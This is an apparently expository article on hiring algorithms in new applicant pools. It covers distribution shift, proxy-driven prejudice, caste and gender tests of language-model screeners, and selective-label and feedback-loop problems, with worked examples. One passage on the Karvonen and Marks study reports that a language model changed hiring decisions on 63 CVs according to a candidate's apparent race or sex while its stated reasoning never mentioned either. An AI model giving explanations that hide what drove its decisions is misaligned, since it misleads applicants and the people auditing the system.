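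Puerto Rico's model missed almost all high earners in every group, so the gap between groups was small. A hiring system that rejected nearly all qualified applicants in every group would satisfy the equal opportunity criterion in the same way.

Ghodsi and colleagues conclude that a model does better where the population resembles its training data, but their summary table only weakly supports this. North Carolina, whose population is the most similar to those of other states, has a combined error gap of 0.35. Massachusetts, the least similar, has 0.30, and Idaho, in the middle, has 0.17. They compared populations using only features, so the comparison could not detect concept shift.

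The two studies tested different things, so their findings on local models do not necessarily conflict. Ding and colleagues tested a separate model for each state within that state, and these models were more accurate than one national model (82.8% against 81.7%). Ghodsi and colleagues tested local models outside the places they were trained on, and there the national model was fairer. An employer's own model may likewise suit its usual applicants very well but be a poor choice for a new pool. The national model had training data that was both more varied and larger (the smallest state had only 3,154 records), and the comparison does not show how much each contributed to its advantage.

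### Later tests

Research from 2025 and 2026 has found the same weaknesses in newer models and methods. In *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026), a model trained on Californians overestimated average income in the four other states tested, by 28.6% in Alabama, 23.2% in Oregon, 14.0% in Texas and 8.0% in Massachusetts. The model had 17 facts about each person but not where they lived. Similar jobs pay differently in different states, so concept shift is a likely cause.

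Mixing sources of data helps to some extent. *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) compared ways of choosing training records from five large states to predict incomes across the whole country. Records from a single state produced poor predictions. Equal numbers from all five did better, and a mix chosen to suit the national population did better still.

Standard fairness methods are less reliable for people unlike those in the training data. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained models with several of these methods on Californian data about public health insurance and tested them on eight states, including California. Three established methods hardly differed from a model with no fairness method. The paper's own method had the smallest gaps between groups in every state.

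Methods that correct for distribution shift can also fail. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) tested several on income data from different states. Its new methods improved on the older ones, but in states such as California, New York and Tennessee, their margins of error still included the true value less often than they should.

Newer kinds of model also have this problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine models already trained to make predictions from many different tables of data. In tasks about credit, voting and lead exposure in children, all nine did worse when the population changed. The drop ranged from 0.003, which hardly matters, to 0.060.

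### Evidence that interview scores carry over

Studies of interview scoring report more favourable results and, unlike the census studies, concern real job applicants. Employees of assessment vendors wrote much of this research.

In *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can score answers to a question it was not trained on. The researchers came from the vendor Modern Hire, Amazon, other companies and several universities. They used 7,017 answers to seven questions about providing exceptional service, from applicants to more than 50 organisations. Four questions were part of an online assessment and described hypothetical situations. The other three were part of a video interview and asked about past behaviour. Experts had rated every answer.

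When the researchers trained and tested a model on the same question, its scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.75 on average. When they trained it on other questions in the same format, the average fell to 0.47. The model still did nearly as well on some questions, with a correlation of 0.70 on one, but the correlation was only 0.04 on another. When they trained it on the other format, the average was 0.35. The researchers' target for practical use was 0.60, close to the agreement between two experts (0.62).

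A fairly small number of answers to the new question fixed most of the failures. The researchers kept the training set at 800 answers and replaced some of them with answers to the new question. When all the training questions shared the new question's format, replacing about 200 to 270 answers raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.65, and the weakest question's from 0.16 to 0.61. Adding more answers to the old questions made little difference. As with the shared line, the training data had to include examples of what was different about the new case.

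The study changed the questions but kept the population the same. Its definition of the ability to score a new question is limited to "the same population of participants", so its results do not show what happens when applicants come from a new demographic group or country.

The other study, *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, compared scores from HireVue's interview models with job performance. Four of the five authors worked at HireVue and the fifth at Utah State University. They built models for 15 competencies from interviews for many jobs and industries, then applied them at five organisations whose data they had not used in training. The 1,124 people in these samples included call centre staff and maintenance workers. Their interview scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with measures of job performance.

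The predictions carried over to new workplaces, with consistent correlations of 0.20 to 0.27. The relationship is modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in performance (0.24² ≈ 0.06). In earlier research, structured interviews scored by people have an average correlation of 0.32.

Liff and colleagues also report small differences between demographic groups. In the data used to build the models, average scores for women, older applicants and racial minorities were between 0.14 standard deviations below and 0.06 above those of the comparison groups. The range at four of the organisations was slightly wider, from 0.20 below to 0.10 above. The gaps in the first dataset are small partly because HireVue's design penalises such differences. The researchers had no record of applicants' race, sex or age for that dataset, so they used software to guess these from video images. An earlier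 study had found the software right about race 87% of the time. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and can make a gap look smaller than it is.

In the shared-line example, groups A and B have identical average scores even though the model underrates every member of B by 1.9. To detect this kind of error, an evaluator would need to compare scores with later performance within each group, which none of the study's five research questions covers.

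All the interviews took place in the United States, and the researchers leave other countries, languages and cultures to future work. A US call centre considering these models for a similar job has some direct evidence that the scores apply to its applicants. An Australian hospital recruiting nurses who trained abroad would be using the models in a different country, for a different job and with different applicants, so it would need evidence from its own applicants.

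## What happens to learned prejudices in a new applicant pool

A model stores a learned prejudice as weights on features. It usually has no input for sex or ethnicity, so the prejudice acts through proxies, which are features correlated with a protected trait. Career gaps, for example, are correlated with motherhood. When an employer uses the model on new applicants, the weights stay the same, but different people may have those features. The prejudice can then disappear, reverse or fall on a group that was never in the training data.

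### Who has the proxy

Suppose a firm's managers gave low ratings to staff who had returned from parental leave, although these people worked as well as everyone else. A model trained on the ratings takes 10 points off the score of anyone with a career gap. If two groups are otherwise alike, the difference this makes to their average scores is:

score gap = w × (share of the first group with Z − share of the second group with Z)

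Here Z is the proxy, the career gap, and w is the penalty of 10 points. The same penalty has very different effects in four invented pools:

| Applicant pool | Who has a career gap | Effect on average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Training population | 40% of women, 5% of men | Women lose 3.5 points relative to men |
| School leavers | Nobody | None |
| A country where military service interrupts careers | 50% of men, 10% of women | Men lose 4 points relative to women |
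| A city with many refugees | 60% of refugees, 5% of others | Refugees lose 5.5 points relative to others |

The refugees lose most, although the training data contained no refugees and no manager had ever rated one. A check that compared only men with women in that city could miss the problem completely. A check on the school leavers would correctly find no gap among them, but the model would still contain the penalty.

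These averages understate the effect on individuals. Every applicant with a gap loses the full 10 points, and the number of people this excludes depends on the cut-off. Suppose scores in the refugee example are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups before the penalty. With a cut-off of 50, the system recommends 44% of refugees and 49.5% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.89. With a cut-off of 85, it recommends 9% and 14.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.62. An employer that becomes more selective can therefore turn a tolerable disparity into a serious one without changing the model or the applicants.

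An adjustment that works in the training population can also fail elsewhere. If the vendor adds 3.5 points to every woman's score, the gap closes in the training population, but in the country with military service, where women were already 4 points ahead, they end up 7.5 points ahead. Even at the original employer, some unfairness may remain among the full set of applicants, which is called residual unfairness.

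The formula assumes that the model adds up the effects of its features. A more flexible model might subtract the 10 points only when a CV has both a gap and another sign of motherhood, such as volunteering at a school. Most former conscripts would then keep their full scores, but a refugee who had volunteered at a school would still lose the 10 points.

### Amazon's CV tool

The best-known example of a learned prejudice in hiring is an Amazon tool that never got past the experimental stage. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the project, who said that a team had been building programs since 2014 to review CVs and rate applicants from one to five stars. According to Recruiter's summary of the report, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), the team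 trained its models on CVs submitted over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool did not treat men and women alike when rating candidates for technical jobs.

According to passages of the report quoted by the blog Super Punch (2018), the tool penalised CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these particular terms, but the sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways.

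Each of these features would affect a different set of people in a new pool. The penalty for the two colleges would have no effect in a country where nobody had attended them. The penalty for "women's" would presumably also have applied to a man who had managed a women's clothing department. The preference for certain verbs might have disadvantaged men who learned English as a second language, if they used those verbs less often.

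The penalty on CVs with the word "women's" suggests either that those CVs had done worse on whatever outcome the models predicted, or that the models measured how closely applicants resembled a mostly male group. A shortage of women in the data does not explain the penalty by itself, since a model does not misjudge a group merely because the group is small.

Later accounts change some details. Goodman's article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, attributes the bias to the make-up of Amazon's existing workforce, whereas the Reuters story describes CVs that applicants had submitted. Goodman also replaces the chess club with rugby. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* implies regular use of what Reuters called an experimental tool. It says Amazon gave up because it could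 not rule out other forms of discrimination. The version of the Reuters story in Arab News (2018) gives another reason, that the technology was returning results almost at random. If so, the tool would have been of little use even without the prejudice.

### Whose prejudices the labels contain

If raters' prejudices are local, an employer that buys a model trained on their ratings could import a prejudice that its own managers do not share. In *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, a 2022 Brookings working paper, Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues had people in two countries grade the same 100 interviews with Indian job seekers.

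The 926 graders in the United States came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the 1,133 in India came from an online survey panel. Each graded three randomly chosen interviews as text, audio or video, and rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to hire the person. They also answered questionnaires about their attitudes. The published analysis covers the audio and video versions.

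In both the United States and India, graders who relied on their feelings, who always sought the best possible outcome or who held elitist views gave higher ratings. In the United States, more patriotic graders gave lower ratings and those with more right-wing authoritarian views gave higher ones, but neither trait made a significant difference in India. Graders who supported women's rights more strongly gave lower ratings in India but not in the United States.

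Most of these results describe how generously graders rated applicants in general. Differences in generosity would not disadvantage any one group, provided the same mix of graders rated everyone. The result closest to a local prejudice is that the effect of elitism depended strongly on the applicant's sex among Indian graders but not among American ones.

Nationality may not be the cause of these differences. The researchers recruited the Indian graders, but not the other group, for their experience in human resources, so the two groups also differed in profession. Only 317 of the Indian graders passed the survey's attention checks, although the researchers say the results were the same for those who failed. Two of the five authors worked for Aspiring Minds, the vendor that supplied the interviews and the scoring software. A more direct test would be to train a separate model on each country's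 ratings and compare their scores for the same applicants.

Teodorescu and colleagues also conclude that the vendor's software corrects for several human biases, but their calculation can't show this. They subtracted each grader's rating from the software's score for the same applicant. Traits that raised a grader's ratings therefore lowered the difference, which they interpret as the software counteracting the bias. But the software's score does not depend on who graded the applicant, and the graders were assigned interviews at random. The same reversal would appear if the software had given every applicant an identical score.

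When the researchers used the human ratings to determine who was qualified, the software's errors favoured women, whether the graders were American or Indian. So some prejudices in the labels may be local, but an evaluator cannot assume that all of them are.

### Caste and surnames

A screener built on a general language model has too many weights for anyone to find its penalty for a career gap by inspecting them. Researchers instead change one cue in an application, such as the name, and compare the outputs. This test can reveal a prejudice against a group only if the model can connect the cue with that group.

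The effect of a learned prejudice against certain surnames can vary within one country. In the Indian state of Bihar, many names include a caste surname. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), a language model identified members of Scheduled Castes from Bihar names with 93.3% accuracy. Scheduled Castes are groups, formerly called "untouchable", for whom India reserves some public positions. Names in Rajasthan appear to have fewer consistent markers of caste. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), which used land records from Bihar and the names of elected village heads in Rajasthan, also found that accuracy depends heavily on region and community. A hiring system that penalizes caste surnames would therefore affect many Scheduled Caste applicants in Bihar but probably miss more of them in Rajasthan.

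Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, found a large caste bias in two older models. They asked each model to choose three of 12 CVs for an engineering job and repeated this 1,000 times. Four CVs had surnames associated with Scheduled Castes, four had surnames associated with Scheduled Tribes (India's indigenous groups), and four had surnames from the rest of the population, which the researchers treat as the dominant group. They assigned names to CVs at random, so a fair model would give each group about a third of the places. The table shows the dominant group's share:

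| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples given | 84% | 64% |
| Shown three earlier hires, one from each group | 43% | 37% |

Three example CVs removed most of the bias. The same model might give a different result for an employer whose earlier hires all came from the dominant group, but Zaveri and Shah did not test this.

Two other studies found no reliable caste effect. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) put names signalling different castes, regions and sexes into 50 interview transcripts from Indian students. Neither caste nor region significantly changed GPT-4o's scores, and a small effect of sex was no longer significant under a stricter test. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, trying 80 different names on each CV. It found no significant difference between surnames from Scheduled Castes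 and Tribes and other surnames.

Although the average gap in that study was near zero, some individual scores differed sharply. For one IT job, "Pooja Nadar", a name from the Scheduled group, and "Pooja Duraisamy", a name from outside it, both scored 85. After the researchers removed two qualifications from both CVs, the same model gave them 55 and 78. For a legal job, another model gave 78 to "Sneha Yadav", whose surname the researchers placed in the Scheduled group, and 55 to "Sneha Jha", whose surname they did not. Roy and colleagues picked out these pairs afterwards, so the differences may reflect inconsistent scoring rather than a response to caste, though either would disadvantage the applicant with the lower score.

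The findings may conflict less than they appear to, because the tasks were different. Suppose a model scores 12 equally good CVs out of 100 and gives them all the same score, except that the four with dominant-caste surnames get one extra point. The average gap between the groups is one point, but all three places on a shortlist would go to CVs with dominant-caste surnames. Choosing among close candidates can therefore reveal a preference that barely shows in the scores. The models also differ in age, so the studies cannot show how much of the improvement came from newer models and how much from an easier test.

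### Indian and British interviews

Rao and colleagues replaced names, cities and other identifying details in 99 interview transcripts from Indian students and 95 from job seekers in the UK and Ireland. They then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to score the answers on five-point scales. Both models gave the Indian transcripts lower scores for hireability, overall impression and storytelling. A gap of 0.44 points in hireability remained after the researchers controlled for differences in vocabulary, sentence length, readability and confidence of expression.

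Prejudice may not explain all of this. The Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the other group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. Without an independent measure of how good the answers were, the study cannot separate bias against Indian ways of speaking from a real difference between the samples.

Rao and colleagues' figures give little support to their suggestion that the models penalise long sentences, which may be common in formal Indian English. Each extra word per sentence is associated with a hireability score 0.014 points lower. But it also lowers the readability index they used by about one point, which is associated with a score 0.016 points higher, so the two effects almost cancel out. The evidence that the models prefer long words is clearer, because an extra tenth of a syllable per word is associated with a gain of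 about 0.14 points. That preference would help or harm a group depending on its vocabulary, whatever its country.

A test that only swapped names within the Indian transcripts would have shown almost no difference. An employer that relied on that test could still face a large gap between Indian and British applicants.

### Women ahead in some tests, men in others

Many tests with English-language CVs have found that language models score women slightly above men with the same qualifications. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) cite a test by Rozado that found this pattern in nearly all of the 22 models it covered, across 70 professions. They tested whether the pattern would also appear in Japan, where women hold about 11% of management positions.

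The researchers took 60 anonymised CVs, mostly describing American careers, and had a language model convert them into the standard Japanese format. They attached 12 male and 12 female Japanese first names to each CV and asked five models in Japanese to score each candidate out of ten. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, and the difference was significant in every model except Llama 3.3 70B. Women even scored 0.14 points higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture.

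In this case the bias did carry over to a new country, or at least to a new language and CV format. This was partly because the researchers chose only names with endings strongly associated with one sex and excluded unisex names, so the names were as clear a proxy for sex as possible. The average effect would probably be smaller among real applicants, some of whom have ambiguous names.

The direction of a model's bias can change with the question it is asked, even for American CVs. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with identical work history, education and skills. Five models, most of them older ones such as GPT-3.5, estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received higher estimates, by 0.98%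 to 2.82%. Differences between racial groups were less consistent. A model could well rate a woman's CV higher and still estimate a lower salary for her, because its training text reflects a world in which women earn less.

Part of the salary gap came from wording. The male versions used phrases such as "technical lead", and the female versions used phrases such as "people manager". In a follow-up with 300 CVs, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-style wording raised the salary estimate in all eight cases they tested, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The gap would therefore be smaller in a pool where men and women describe themselves in similar terms, and a man who called himself "empathetic"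 could also receive a lower estimate.

### CVs without names

Removing the names in the Japanese study eliminated nearly all of the female advantage. This had to happen because the male and female versions differed only in the name, whereas real CVs contain other clues to gender.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 language models on CVs without names for jobs in Singapore. They wrote 100 CVs and made 40 versions of each, adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. None of the jobs required a particular language or ethnicity.

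The line listing languages was enough for one model to identify the candidate's ethnic group almost perfectly. Without any of the added details, the model did no better than guessing. Hobbies and activities revealed sex. Across all models, Chinese men ranked highest on average and Indian and Malay candidates lowest. When the researchers changed only the stated language, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tested.

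The ranking was fairly consistent across models, but the differences were modest. When models compared each CV with a version without the added details, the best-placed group's win rate averaged about 7 percentage points higher than the worst-placed group's. Some activities could also be relevant to the job, such as a robotics club for an engineer, but that cannot explain the result for language alone, because the jobs had no language requirement.

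When models scored the CVs one at a time, male versions ranked above female versions in all four ethnic groups, the opposite of the Japanese result. But when models compared CVs directly, Indian and Malay women ranked above men from the same groups. The Japanese study signalled sex through names and the Singaporean study through hobbies and activities, so the models may have been responding to the hobbies themselves. The results therefore don't show that the models favour men in Singapore and women in Japan.

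An American audit would have predicted these results poorly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, for example, takes its names from lists of distinctively Black and White names used in US field experiments. A test with those names cannot show how a model treats someone who lists Malay among their languages. Tan and colleagues also warn against assuming that their own results apply elsewhere.

### When the employer's text changes

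A language-model screener receives the employer's instructions, and often a description of the company, along with each CV. Changing either text can make a prejudice appear or disappear even if the applicants stay the same.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested instructions telling models not to discriminate. The instructions seemed to work in simple tests, where a model received a CV and a short task description. For four open models, interview invitation rates differed by less than about 2 percentage points between Black and White candidates and between men and women.

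The researchers then added the kind of text a real employer might use, such as the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The instructions stayed in place, but gaps of up to 12 points appeared. With text from Meta's website, the gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11. Wherever such gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. This is the same direction as the racial gaps in some of the later models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

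Small changes to the task had unpredictable effects. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only yes or no, Meta's text produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps vanished when the models had to explain their reasoning first, then returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That last test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers deleted Meta's praise for diversity, which had seemed a likely cause.

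Karvonen and Marks also removed names and added membership of a college alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the patterns inside the models that distinguished Black from White candidates in a separate set of examples. This suggests the college was at least partly a proxy for race, although differences in the colleges' prestige may also have contributed to the gap.

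Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed any of this. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. Neither race nor sex appeared in its reasoning in any of those cases.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. The results still undermine a common kind of assurance, in which a vendor tests its screener with a short, neutral prompt. An employer will use a different prompt, so the screener will receive input the vendor didn't test, even if the applicants are exactly the same.

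### When a prejudice carries over

A prejudice carries over to a new pool when the same proxies, such as names, mark the same groups and the system responds to them in the same way. This happened with Japanese names that clearly indicate gender. Caste prejudice may not carry over in the same way to applicants from Rajasthan, where fewer surnames reveal caste. The system's response can also change, as it did when adding a company description led the models to respond differently to the same candidates.

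If the employer can see a model's weights, it can use the score-gap formula to estimate the effect before scoring anyone. It should do this for every heavily weighted feature, and for groups the vendor never considered, such as the refugees in the earlier example. If the model is flexible, the employer also has to check combinations of features.

To test a language model for learned prejudices, an employer has to change the cues found in its own applicants' CVs and measure the effect on the model's output, using the job description and instructions it plans to give the model. Ready-made audit datasets help only if they include those cues.

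A clean result covers only the cues, groups and task in the test, and a finding of prejudice has the same limits.

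## Learning only from people who were hired

An employer learns how well people do a job only by employing them, so its performance records leave out everyone its recruiters rejected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A group may apply in large numbers for years and still be almost absent from the records because recruiters rejected most of its members.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied a large US company that received 88,666 applications for analytical jobs between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their CVs, and the company hired 0.6%. Of the nearly 49,000 people who applied in the first two years, only 296 had a performance rating. Black and Hispanic people submitted 13% of the applications but made up less than 5% of those hired, or fewer than 30 people.

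*Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) notes that a model trained on records of people who were hired has to score a more varied set of applicants. Testing has the same problem because, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decision process that the system is meant to improve.

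### Three ways to handle the missing outcomes

A developer can train only on people the employer hired, train the model to predict the hiring decision itself, or count everyone the employer rejected as a failure. Li and colleagues describe the last two approaches as common. The choice of approach can determine which group the model favours.

Suppose groups A and B are equally able. In each, half the applicants interview well, and 80% of these would perform well in the job. The other half interview badly, and 40% of them would perform well, so the overall rate is 60%. Nobody records how the interviews went. Recruiters hired everyone from A, but only those from B who interviewed well. A model that knows each applicant's group would make these predictions:

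| Training method | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| Predict performance, using only people hired | 60% | 80% |
| Predict the hiring decision, using all applicants | 100% | 50% |
| Predict performance, counting rejected applicants as failures | 60% | 40% |

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that this pattern is general. When a model learns from the performance of people who were hired, harsher past screening of a group makes the model more favourable to that group. This effect, which they call bias reversal, happens because only the strongest members of the group were hired, and the model attributes their unrecorded strengths to the whole group. Under the other two methods, the model reproduces the recruiters' prejudice.

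Bias reversal occurs only if the recruiters used relevant information that the data lack, held one group to a higher standard, and recorded performance without prejudice. A different kind of prejudice can have the opposite effect. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a hypothetical manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires only women with below-average interviews. The records then understate how well women perform. In the example above, if recruiters had hired only the members of B who interviewed badly, the model trained on hires would predict 40% for B instead of 80%.

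Knowing that past recruiters were prejudiced is not enough to predict which way the model will err, so an evaluator should ask the vendor how it handled rejected applicants when training the model.

### Fair on the records, unfair in the full pool

Many developers adjust a model to satisfy a fairness condition such as equal opportunity. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) examined how well that adjustment works when the training data contain only selected people.

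They write Z = 1 for a person whose outcome is in the data and T = 1 for a person in the target population, meaning the people the system will score. In hiring, Z = 1 covers the people earlier recruiters hired and T = 1 covers all applicants. Equal opportunity can hold in either population:

- **In the records:** P(recommended, given qualified, group A and Z = 1) = P(recommended, given qualified, group B and Z = 1)
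- **In the full pool:** P(recommended, given qualified, group A and T = 1) = P(recommended, given qualified, group B and T = 1)

The developer can check only the first equation, but it is the second that matters to applicants.

Suppose 60% of qualified applicants in both groups, A and B, have high scores and 40% have middling ones. Recruiters hired qualified people with high or middling scores from group A, but only those with high scores from group B. The developer then sets a cut-off for each group so that the system recommends 60% of the qualified people on record in that group.

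| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 100 |
| With high scores | 60 | 60 |
| With middling scores | 40 | 40 |
| Qualified people on record | 100 | 60 |
| Qualified applicants recommended | 60 | 36 |
| Recommendation rate on the records | 60% | 60% |
| Recommendation rate in the full pool | 60% | 36% |

For A, the cut-off falls between the two bands. Everyone on record from B is in the high band, so B's cut-off has to fall inside that band to exclude 40% of them. The system rejects 24 high-scoring members of B and all 40 with middling scores. A fairness report based on the records would show no difference between the groups.

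In this example, the adjustment creates the gap. A single cut-off between the bands would have recommended 60% of qualified applicants in both groups. But on the records, it would have recommended 60% of A and 100% of B, which looks like bias against A. A developer who corrected that apparent bias would harm B. Kallus and Zhou's result can therefore be true alongside bias reversal, because Rambachan and Roth analysed models without a fairness adjustment.

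Kallus and Zhou's formula for the gap starts with the share of each group's qualified people who fall below the cut-off in the records, minus the share who fall below it in the full pool. The gap is A's result minus B's. For A, the share is 40% in both populations, so the result is 0. For B, it is 40% in the records and 64% in the full pool, so the result is −24 points. The gap is 0 − (−24), or 24 points in A's favour.

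They also prove that, under certain conditions, the gap must disadvantage the group that faced harsher screening. The strictest condition is that qualified members of A score no higher overall in the records than in the full pool, and qualified members of B score no lower, with a real difference in at least one group. No adjusted model can then favour B, and at least one will disadvantage it. The example meets this condition.

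Real employers often won't, because sensible recruiters prefer high scorers from every group, so the records make both groups look better than they are. A weaker condition covers this case. If, across some range of cut-offs, the records always overstate B's quality more than A's, any adjusted model with both cut-offs in that range will be unfair to B.

The unfairness does not arise if past decisions depended only on group membership. Suppose recruiters had hired every qualified member of A and a random third of the qualified members of B. B would have fewer records, but about 60% of them would still be high scorers, and the same cut-off would work for both groups. The problem arises when recruiters hold B to a higher standard, because this changes the kind of person on record as well as the number.

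None of Kallus and Zhou's data came from hiring. They first simulated 100,000 loan applicants, with repayment records only for those whose loans were approved. Any model adjusted to approve the same share of creditworthy people in each group on those records put the disadvantaged group at a further disadvantage among all applicants. This held for every share from 58% to 95%.

They then trained a model on New York police records of people whom officers had stopped and searched. The model chose whom to stop for a suspected weapon, and they adjusted it to target 11% of the innocent people in every racial group in those records. They estimated that, across the city's population, it would target 11% of innocent White people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of White Hispanic people. These estimates assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped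 were like those they didn't stop, which is doubtful, since officers choose whom to stop.

A third test, on credit card holders, shows that the rule used in past screening can affect which group a model treats unfairly. When Kallus and Zhou deleted the 10% of people with the lowest incomes, a range of adjusted models became unfair to younger people, but when they deleted the 10% with the lowest income per dependent, the models became unfair to older people. An evaluator therefore needs to know which rule earlier recruiters applied, including any minimum grade or years of experience.

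If the employer kept the rejected applications, reweighting the records can sometimes correct the fairness check. Reweighting would not help in the 60% and 36% example, because no middling member of B is on record to receive extra weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail on selective labels, even when past decisions depended only on recorded information.

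### Retraining on the system's own choices

Once a hiring system determines whom the employer hires, it also determines whose outcomes will be in the next set of training data. This limits what the model can learn from retraining, which vendors often present as a way to keep it up to date.

Return to the two equally able groups with unrecorded interviews, and suppose the employer replaces its recruiters with the model that counts rejected applicants as failures. It hires everyone with a prediction above 50%. The model predicts 60% for A and 40% for B, so the employer hires all of A and none of B. It then retrains the model on the old records plus an equally large new set of applicants:

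| | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 40% |
| After one retraining | 60% | 20% |
| After two | 60% | 13% |

The prediction for B falls because each round of rejections is added to the data as failures, even though nobody from B has performed badly in the meantime.

Training only on people who were hired avoids this false evidence. In the same example, a model trained this way starts with a prediction of 80% for B, so the employer hires all of B's new applicants. Only 60% of them perform well, and retraining lowers the prediction to 67%. Hiring from the group corrected an estimate that was too high, but an estimate that is too low may never be corrected, because the employer stops hiring from the group.

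Such an underestimate can begin by chance. Suppose half of all workers in both groups perform well, and the employer has hired 100 people from A and 10 from B. Fifty of those from A performed well, but only three of those from B. When the true rate is one half, ten hires will do this badly or worse 17% of the time. If the employer then hires only from A, the estimate for B stays at 30% because no new data on B comes in. If seven of the ten had performed well, the employer would have hired more people from B and discovered that its estimate was too high.

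*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) analyses a labour market in which unprejudiced firms hire one worker each and share their records. The groups of workers are equally skilled, but the firms have to learn separately how to interpret each group's applications. When the groups are the same size, the firms' mistakes become rare over time. When one group is smaller, the firms may underestimate it early on and then rarely hire from it, which Komiyama and Noda call perpetual underestimation. The expected loss in this case keeps growing in proportion to the number of hires.

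The error in the group's scores grows as its share of the records shrinks. In the example above, B's share falls from 9% to 1% after ten more years of hiring only from A. With the same penalty on large weights as in the earlier example, a model would add back 1.3 of the 2 points missing from B's scores when B's share is 9%, but only 0.3 when it is 1%.

Small initial differences can also greatly affect individual careers. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a firm can give a task to only one of two workers at a time. The firm starts with the worker who seems slightly more promising and keeps that worker permanently after a success. In one version, the other worker has much worse prospects even when the two were almost equal at the start.

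*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns that low admission rates for a group may also discourage its members from applying, until the group disappears from the candidate pool. An employer could then no longer calculate the group's selection rate.

Someone rejected by one employer may find work elsewhere and show that the rejection was a mistake, but this is less likely if other employers use the same vendor. In the pymetrics data, 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for rejection from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues found that this was more than chance would produce.

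### Interviewing people to learn about them

An employer can break this cycle by choosing some applicants partly for what it will learn from them. Li and colleagues tested a rule that does this by adding a bonus to the scores of applicants about whom the model is uncertain. It works as follows:

1. Fit a model to past interviews and predict each applicant's chance of getting the job and accepting it, if interviewed.
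2. Measure how far the applicant's features are from the average in the training data. A difference counts for more on a feature that varies little in those data.
3. Multiply this measure by 1.96 and add it to the prediction.
4. Interview the applicants with the highest totals.
5. Add the results to the training data, then refit the model and recalculate the bonuses.

For a single feature, the measure in step 2 is the applicant's distance from the average, divided by the square root of the sum of squared distances in the training data. Suppose a hospital has interviewed 900 nurses with domestic diplomas and hired 25% of them, and interviewed 100 with foreign diplomas and hired 15%. It then interviews 150 more nurses with foreign diplomas and again hires 15%.

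| | Domestic diploma | Foreign diploma |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Bonus at the start | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Total at the start | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Bonus after 150 more interviews | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Total after 150 more interviews | 0.28 | 0.26 |

At the start, the rule prefers nurses with foreign diplomas. After the extra interviews, their bonus is smaller and the rule prefers the other nurses. If the hospital had hired 30% of the 150, the prediction for foreign diplomas would have risen to 0.24 and their total would have been 0.35, so the rule would have kept selecting them. The bonus gives a group a chance to show that the model's prediction is wrong, but it does not guarantee them a permanent share of interviews.

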